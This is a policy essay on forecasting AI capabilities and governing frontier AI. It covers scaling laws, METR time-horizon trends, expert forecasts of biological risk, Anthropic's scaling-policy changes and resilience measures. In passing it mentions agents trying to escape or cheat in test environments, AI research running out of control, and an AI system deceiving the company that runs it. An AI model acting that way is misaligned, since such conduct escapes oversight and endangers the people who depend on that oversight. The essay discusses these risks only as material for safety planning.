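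Some barriers work even against routes to harm that nobody has listed. Cutting a test environment off from the internet protects outsiders whether an agent is trying to escape, cheating or following a criminal's orders, as long as the barrier holds. Threat models can help find these barriers, because a step that appears in many known routes will probably appear in some unknown ones too. Institutes should spend more on blocking those shared steps than on refining the probability of any single route, and should add a new route to the threat model whenever an incident reveals one.

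## Projecting from today's measurements to future models

A threat model lists the abilities that would make an AI system dangerous, but governments also need some idea of when models will have them. Forecasters can reason from computing power to a model's prediction error, from prediction error to benchmark scores, and from scores to effects on the world. The first step is fairly reliable, but the last, which matters most to governments, is the weakest.

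### From computing power to prediction error

When developers train bigger models on more text with the same method, the models' prediction error, measured as pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), falls along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. A simple version is:

L = E + k / Cᵃ

L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. E is the lowest loss any model could reach, since some of the text is unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, k and a by training a series of small models. A longer version of the formula has separate terms for the size of the model and the amount of training text.

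Suppose the floor is 0.50, a is 0.15 and a model has a loss of 0.90. The model could at best remove the 0.40 above the floor, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that part by 0.71:

| Compute | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 0.90 | |
| 10 times | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 100 times | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 times | 0.64 | 0.06 |

Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and lowers the loss by less. Developers use curves like this to predict a large model's loss before they pay to train it, and Kaplan notes that they can then use the loss to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining.

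The prediction holds only while the training method stays the same, because a better method changes the constants. It also depends on the floor, which nobody knows. If the floor were 0.65, a hundred times as much compute would lower the loss only to about 0.78.

### From prediction error to test scores

Models with lower loss usually score higher, but loss doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Jakub Pachocki acknowledges in OpenAI's post on perplexity that it wasn't clear beforehand that major advances in hacking and mathematics would appear at losses below 0.8. A forecast based on loss would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which thezvi attributes to later training.

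Even a simple multiple-choice score is hard to predict from loss. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40%. It is scored correct if the three wrong answers have 20% each, but incorrect if one of them has 45%. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

Researchers have disputed since about 2022 whether some abilities appear suddenly. On certain tests, small models scored close to zero and larger ones abruptly did well. Critics replied that the scoring rule often created the jump. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and earns a mark only if all ten are right:

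| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model can improve steadily at each step of a task while its score for the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A tester who had recorded the results for each step would have expected the rise.

The critics are right that a smoother measure makes forecasting easier, and that is a good reason to give partial credit. But someone who needs all ten steps, such as an attacker, really does go from almost certain failure to frequent success. Before the jump happens, a forecaster also has to choose the right steps to record. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving them one after another. A count of solved problems can't show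 whether earlier models had been getting steadily closer to solving them.

### Forecasting from published scores

Few people outside the large companies can afford to train a series of models. They can use the scores of models that already exist instead:

1. Collect many models' scores on many benchmarks, and compress them into a few numbers that account for most of the differences.
2. Within each family of models, estimate how those numbers rise with the logarithm of training compute.
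3. Fit an S-shaped curve that links the numbers to the benchmark of interest, using weaker models, and extend it to stronger ones.

With a single ability number s, the two fitted equations are:

s = u × log C + v

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ws + b))

The values of u and v differ between families, because some developers get more ability from the same compute. All families share w and b, so a forecaster can combine models from different developers. The approach costs almost nothing, but it carries over any contamination in the published scores and may fail when a new training method changes the relationship between abilities. Many developers no longer disclose their training compute, which makes the second step harder.

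Naam describes a simpler shortcut of the same kind. Among the models METR has measured, a rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 in March 2026. That rise implies 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. This rate is close to METR's direct estimates but adds little independent support for them, since the shortcut comes from METR's data.

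### From scores to real work

Some of the work a benchmark counts as successful is not good enough to use. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, an agent that passed 80% of the tasks would produce usable fixes for only about 40% of them.

Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. METR mostly timed people who were new to the code, which explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

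Forecasters could live with a constant gap, because they could correct for it. Whether it is constant depends on the level of success. In March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By October the figures were 46% and 35%. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two figures gives these rough horizons:

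| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, agents improved at real research work about as fast as they did on benchmarks. At 80% they hardly improved, which fits Naam's argument that progress in real work is much slower than the benchmarks imply. The 80% figures are less certain, because they come from extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks at its lower end. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

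The average hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A software trend is therefore a poor basis for predicting when models will be able to complete a particular step in, say, a biological attack.

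### How the doubling time got shorter

METR's estimates of how often the time horizon doubles have fallen a long way, and small differences in the doubling time become large over a year or two:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 7 times | 48 times |
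| METR, January 2026, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17 times | 300 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 100 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 6 times | 34 times |

Not all of the fall from seven months to 4.3 reflects faster progress. On its original tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and 165 days for models since 2023. Switching to the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks lowered the post-2023 estimate to 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. So about half of the change came from starting the trend later and half from using different tasks. The November figure comes from another set of tasks.

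Other evidence supports a real acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures and checked which best predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI dates the faster trend on its combined index to early 2024.

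METR found that steady exponential growth fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so a good fit to past data can't show how long the growth will last.

The measured trend also depends on the token budget. AISI measured its 4.7-month doubling time with 2.5 million tokens per task. At that rate, the horizon doubles about 2.55 times a year and becomes about 6 times as long. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the 4.7-month trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about 4.1 times a year and become about 17 times as long. The two AISI figures cover different periods, so this calculation illustrates how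 much the budget could matter and isn't AISI's forecast.

The choice of trend can move a predicted date by years. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) recall METR's original prediction that AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. The best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, so reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 7.4 doublings. That would happen in mid-2029 if the horizon doubled every seven months, in late 2027 if it doubled every 4.3 months, and in mid-2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months. An institute should plan for the whole range instead of choosing one trend.

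### Forecasts that have come due

In late 2025, 10 to 12 METR staff answered an informal poll about the longest 50% horizon METR would report by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. The best measured horizon was then 2 hours 42 minutes. At the long-run trend of one doubling every seven months, reaching 16 hours would have taken 18 months, so the staff expected faster progress than that.

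In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at around 16 hours, the point above which it considered its measurements unreliable. By November, according to press reports, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Finishing some of these tasks doesn't amount to a 50% horizon of a week, but if models succeed at half of them, the horizon has probably passed 32 hours, which the staff had given less than a one-in-three chance. The staff also gave about a 40% chance that the question would have no clear answer, largely because METR lacked long enough tasks, and that concern was justified.

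Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar forecast in January 2026 and revisited it a month later in Planned Obsolescence. Cotra's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours. If the right figure is about a working week, the January range was more accurate than the revision. A single impressive model is weak evidence for abandoning a forecast, especially when the interval around its score runs from five hours to 66.

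Forecasters have also expected too much. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, writes that before 2025 there were reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt later underestimated progress, expecting AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, whereas METR's central estimate for one company was about 2 times.

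Whether a forecast looks accurate can depend on the measure used to check it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. But according to thezvi, METR's finding on the speed of research put progress several months ahead of the scenario. Forecasts are therefore much easier to check if they name the measure, the tasks and the date.

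Cotra also raises a problem with forecasting very long horizons. A one-hour repair is hard to split between people, but a project that takes one person a month can usually be split into smaller jobs. If agents can do two-week jobs and coordinate with each other, they might finish projects of almost any size, and the measured horizon could rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a large project well is difficult. The time a whole team needs might be a better scale for such projects.

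### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

A trend can break even when the measure stays the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses of 13 models that OpenAI trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same collection of OpenAI's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The scaling formula predicts smaller and smaller falls unless compute grows ever faster or training methods improve.

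The difference matters because Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

Whether the new rate will last depends on its cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the simplest explanation is a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog. OpenAI credits the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. But it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, which could keep the pace high.

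The curve's shape may also come from how progress was measured. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that it is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test data are limited. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would have hidden some progress and made the early trend look too flat. The change wouldn't explain a steep fall among later models that all split text the same way.

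Some combination of a backlog and real acceleration seems most likely, though a few models over less than a year are too little evidence to be sure. People had already misread the flat years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines declared scaling dead in late 2024, and the disappointing GPT-4.5 reinforced those doubts in early 2025. Extending the flat trend into 2026 would have produced a forecast that was far too low, and extending the steep one now could produce one that is too high.

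### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside attempt to find out whether AI is speeding up its own development. Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 key staff and had access to data on training, compute and the scores of unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

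METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, Infobae reports. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic without AI would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Staff guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents gave their answers little thought and a faster researcher doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

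There are other explanations for the acceleration. METR acknowledges that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR cannot fully answer these objections in public because of Anthropic's redactions.

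The shape of the curve is also disputed. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) replotted METR's chart and saw a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a moderate acceleration to about 1.6 times the earlier slope. Models on METR's faster trend gain about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, compared with about 15 before. On dprkay's reading, the gain over the next year would be about 25 points, while a single jump with no lasting change would mean a return to about 15. These three readings share much of the same past data but lead to quite different forecasts. Marcus points out that Mythos was not far off trend on the broader Epoch index, which is some evidence against a general break.

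The answer affects Anthropic's commitments. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said it had not reached that point. METR's estimate from the index is a speedup of 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the threshold of 2 is well within the interval. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A threshold like this should specify how sure the company has to be that it has been crossed. Otherwise, the company can wait for certainty while its research keeps speeding up.

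METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### What unreleased models hide

METR's public horizon chart includes only released models, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable ones. Each measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and a model may come out months after its developer starts using it. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a six-month delay means the best internal model has a horizon about 2.6 times as long as the chart shows.

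A constant delay before release would shift the trend without changing its slope, but a changing delay would be more misleading. If developers held models back for longer, public progress would appear to slow even if internal progress continued or sped up.

In the Anthropic study, METR saw scores for three internal models that were better than any public model. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and newer unreleased models helped raise it to 1.9. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

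Companies can also run their internal models with far more compute than outside testers can afford, so even a released model may perform better for its developer than it did in public tests.

Governments could reduce the blind spot by requiring developers to report internal scores and the date each model finished training. OpenAI already supports compulsory reporting on how much AI is speeding up AI research. An institute would still need to repeat some of the tests itself, since a developer's choice of tasks, token budget and treatment of cheating can change the trend as much as a new model does.

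## Using expert judgement and acting before the evidence is in

Even if developers reported every internal score, a government couldn't use them to work out how likely a disaster is. For events that have never happened, that estimate has to come from people's judgement. A committee discussion is a poor way to get one, because the first or most senior person to speak can sway everyone else.

### How to ask experts for a probability

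A careful exercise in expert judgement starts with a question that someone can later settle, such as whether a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Each expert answers alone and writes down reasons. The experts then challenge each other's reasons and revise their answers if they wish, and the organisers usually take the median. Asking for a range also helps. For *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, six subject experts and five superforecasters gave low, middle and high estimates of the yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, so readers can see how unsure each group was.

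A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens first. An expert who gives an attack a 2% chance may think that capable models are unlikely, or that they are likely but wouldn't help attackers much. Asking how likely capable models are, and separately how likely an attack is if they exist, shows which the expert believes. When test results arrive, a government can then update the first estimate without asking again about the second.

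Once the outcomes are known, organisers can score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of five days, and it rains on four. The score is (4 × 0.04 + 0.64) / 5, or 0.16. Someone who said 100% every day would score 0.20, and someone who said 50% would score 0.25. Forecasters therefore do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

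### What forecasters got wrong about AI

The best record comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The organisers hoped discussion and prizes for accuracy would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together, but the forecasts did not converge, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened:

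| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both much worse than answering 50% every time. This comparison is harsh because it includes only things that happened, which favours anyone who expected a lot of progress. The four results are also closer to one surprise than to four, since the same advances in language models led to all of them.

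The forecasters made the opposite mistake about green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

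Taking the median made forecasts considerably more accurate, though still no better than extending the trend. A median cancels out errors in different directions, but not an error that nearly everyone shares, such as expecting AI to improve slowly. An institute should therefore compare expert forecasts with a plain extrapolation and ask the experts to explain any large difference.

### Forecasts of biological risk

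For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute later asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about AI and epidemics. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this before 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

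The experts' forecasts implied that their estimate would then rise fivefold. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group some months later, the median chance of such an outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even with a slightly broader definition. The new group may have trusted safeguards more, or had less confidence in the test. Either way, a conditional forecast made in advance is a weak guide to what experts will believe once the condition is met, so an institute should ask them again at that point.

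This second group also predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial, and expected AI to help novices far more than it did. Virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were the least accurate. Their median forecast for the AI group was 40%, compared with 16% from superforecasters and an actual result of 5.2%. On AI benchmarks, however, domain experts had made better forecasts than superforecasters. The groups were too small for either result to show whose forecasts to trust in general.

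After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change seems reasonable after one trial of models that were already being replaced. If a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

### Why accuracy on near questions doesn't settle rare ones

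The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions about 2025 and their views on any long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest, so their accuracy doesn't help us choose between forecasts for 2100.

Rare events give forecasters very little feedback. Suppose one expert thinks the yearly risk of a large epidemic is 0.3% and another thinks it is 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic are 97% likely if the first is right and 86% likely if the second is, so a quiet decade barely favours the first. It would take about 190 quiet years to favour the first expert by ten to one. Brier scores also barely distinguish the two, because both forecasts score almost perfectly every year until an epidemic happens.

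The skills may also differ, because good short-term forecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened, and a new technology has no such record. That is probably one reason estimates vary so much. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. A government that sees only the median of 0.3% will miss this disagreement, which is the survey's most important finding.

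### How far apart experts are now

Experts also disagree about how soon AI will surpass people, and several changed their minds in November 2026:

| Person | What they are predicting | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | AI better than any human expert before 2029, after an "intelligence explosion" | About 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | The same | Over 50% |
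| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | An AI that can take over AI research | Median of 2027, previously about 2030 |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 |

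Erdil and Kokotajlo mainly disagree about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed stock of computers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says the evidence for such self-improvement is too limited to give it high odds, while Kokotajlo expects AI research to be fully automated soon and progress then to speed up a lot. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) credits his change of view largely to AI's success in mathematics, and argues that AI research rewards the same persistent search through well-defined problems. But research also involves choosing the problem, and METR found that models' evaluation designs were useless to its staff, which is a reason to doubt his argument.

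These forecasts rely partly on the same evidence. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes many people revising their dates in response to METR's study of Anthropic, and Lifland names it as the reason for moving from 2030 to 2027. If that study overestimated the acceleration, all of those revisions are too large. Treating each forecast as separate evidence would therefore overstate how much evidence there is.

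The gap between 20% and 50% matters less for policy than it seems, though, because Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. Few governments would ignore a 20% chance of such a large change within three years.

### Two dilemmas about timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can steer a new technology early on, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Cities, for example, had grown up around cars before anyone understood what exhaust fumes did to health.

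The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments that act early may adopt rules that prove useless or needlessly restrictive, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may arrive before the protections. Collingridge worried most about technologies becoming entrenched over decades, whereas the evidence dilemma is worst when abilities change faster than anyone can study them. For example, by the time the results of the 2025 laboratory trial came out, newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

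Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions whose mistakes are quick to notice and easy to correct. This is a useful test for each proposed answer.

### Waiting for harm, and the case that AI is a normal technology

Societies usually regulate after something goes wrong. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their practices. Waiting avoids regulating imaginary dangers, and it works well when accidents are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to survive.

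The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for something close to this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a model's abilities do little by themselves, and that the risk depends mainly on how people deploy it. Deployment is slow because organisations have to change how they work and regulators are cautious about using AI in hospitals or power stations. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two other reasons it is slow: some systems can learn only from failures in real use, and people are reluctant to be test subjects while developers fix the faults. On this view, society can deal with most problems as they appear, and should put its defences where attacks arrive, for example in email filters rather than in the model that wrote the scam.

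This is convincing for harms that need wide adoption, such as job losses or bad medical advice. It also fits the biology trial, where high scores didn't lead to laboratory success. But some harms need only one user or one company. A criminal can use a downloaded model without waiting for institutions to adopt it, and AI companies adopt their own tools quickly. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. That is the company's own measure, but if it is even roughly right, adoption there is very fast, and it is happening where a loss of control would do the most damage.

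According to thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano fears that if such research ran out of control, companies probably wouldn't notice in time through their risk assessments and governance. Nobody can show in advance that this will happen, but waiting for harm is a bad rule when the first accident could be the last chance to respond. Several years without an accident wouldn't show that the danger was small.

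### Precaution

Precaution means restricting a technology until someone shows that it is safe enough. Christiano wants a pause in progress on frontier AI algorithms until security and alignment catch up. The argument for precaution is strongest for steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a model that might help make a weapon. A developer who withholds the weights can still publish them a year later if the fear proves groundless.

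A general halt is harder to justify by Collingridge's test, because its harms are large and partly invisible. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead to bans on progress in areas like biomedicine. The author has an obvious interest, but missing a treatment would still harm patients. Pausing can also fail to reduce the danger. Christiano worries that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, someone might steal the system or the methods behind it. Pausing before that point, with much better security, would avoid some of this risk, but rivals would have to agree.

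### Commitments triggered by a measured ability

If-then commitments are meant to escape the dilemma by having developers decide on a response now and carry it out only when the evidence arrives. A developer promises that if a model reaches a stated ability, work will continue only once stricter safeguards are in place. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on how to respond if they arrive.

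Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. On 24 February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable.

Its reasons show how a trigger can fail even when the developer takes it seriously. The measurements were ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It applied the safeguards as a precaution. The uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act, and the federal government showed little interest. Some of the safeguards for later models might also be impossible for one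 company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites an assessment by the research organisation RAND that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Incentives made this worse. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that crossing a threshold could have triggered very expensive measures or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. The old policy also had an escape clause in a footnote, so the promise was always weaker than many readers thought.

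Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors near that level have contained the risk, but its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when a delay would be most useful to the public and most expensive for the company.

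thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads this as basically giving up on hard commitments. Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports, and because an honest policy is better than a promise the company would break. They are right that honesty is an improvement. But the reports mostly rely on Anthropic judging itself, and a report that admits to an unacceptable risk doesn't stop anything.

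The new policy may soon have its first hard case. Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic, in documents for its planned share sale, said it "may imminently meet" its definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is just under the policy's threshold of 2, and the estimate's interval implies very roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above the threshold. This evidence would not trigger a rule that requires proof of danger, but it would trigger one that applies unless the company can rule the danger out.

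Governments could partly solve this problem by setting the trigger in law. The law would bind competitors too, so the first company to reach the trigger would lose less by stopping. An outside body could decide whether a model had reached it, but the measurements would be just as ambiguous.

### Safety margins below the trigger

A safety margin puts the warning threshold below the dangerous level, to allow for measurement error and for progress between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer. The company dropped that figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluations couldn't support a precise number. It also changed the interval between full assessments from three months to six, or less if training had scaled up enough, to give its teams time for better tests.

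The margin might have to be large. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, horizons double every 4.3 months, tests take place every six months, and new safeguards take another six months to build. Horizons would grow by a factor of 6.9 in that year. If the measurement could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3, the alarm should go off at 40 / (6.9 × 2.3), or about two and a half hours. Frontier models passed that level in 2025, long before any reached 40 hours.

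Stopping development at such a low level would be hard to justify, and developers would soon ignore an alarm that seemed constant. Two levels would make more sense. Reaching the lower one would trigger work on safeguards and more frequent testing, which would waste little effort if the alarm were false, and only reaching the higher one would stop a release. Testing every three months and preparing safeguards in advance would also reduce the margin.

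### Resilience

Resilience means making society better able to withstand harm, whichever system or person causes it. Examples include fixing software flaws faster, keeping backups that an intruder can't reach, detecting outbreaks early, and checking who orders synthetic DNA. These measures don't require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous or when. Most would be worth taking even if AI progress stopped, because criminals and natural diseases would remain.

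The biological risk study gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. The median expert thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly risk of a large epidemic would be 1.25%. With stronger protections against misuse of the models and a legal duty on DNA companies to screen customers and orders, the median estimate was 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline. These are opinions about a situation that hasn't occurred, from a group that had misjudged how soon AI would reach expert level. It is still plausible that the measures would lower the risk, because an attacker has to get the material from somewhere. Screening would also work against someone using a stolen or freely downloaded model, while protections built into the model often wouldn't.

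Resilience has limits too. Hospitals and water companies can take years to replace old software, while open models have recently matched closed ones at hacking within 4 to 7 months. No equivalent of DNA screening exists for an AI system that deceives the company running it. Stronger defences elsewhere may limit the damage such a system does, but someone still has to be able to stop it.
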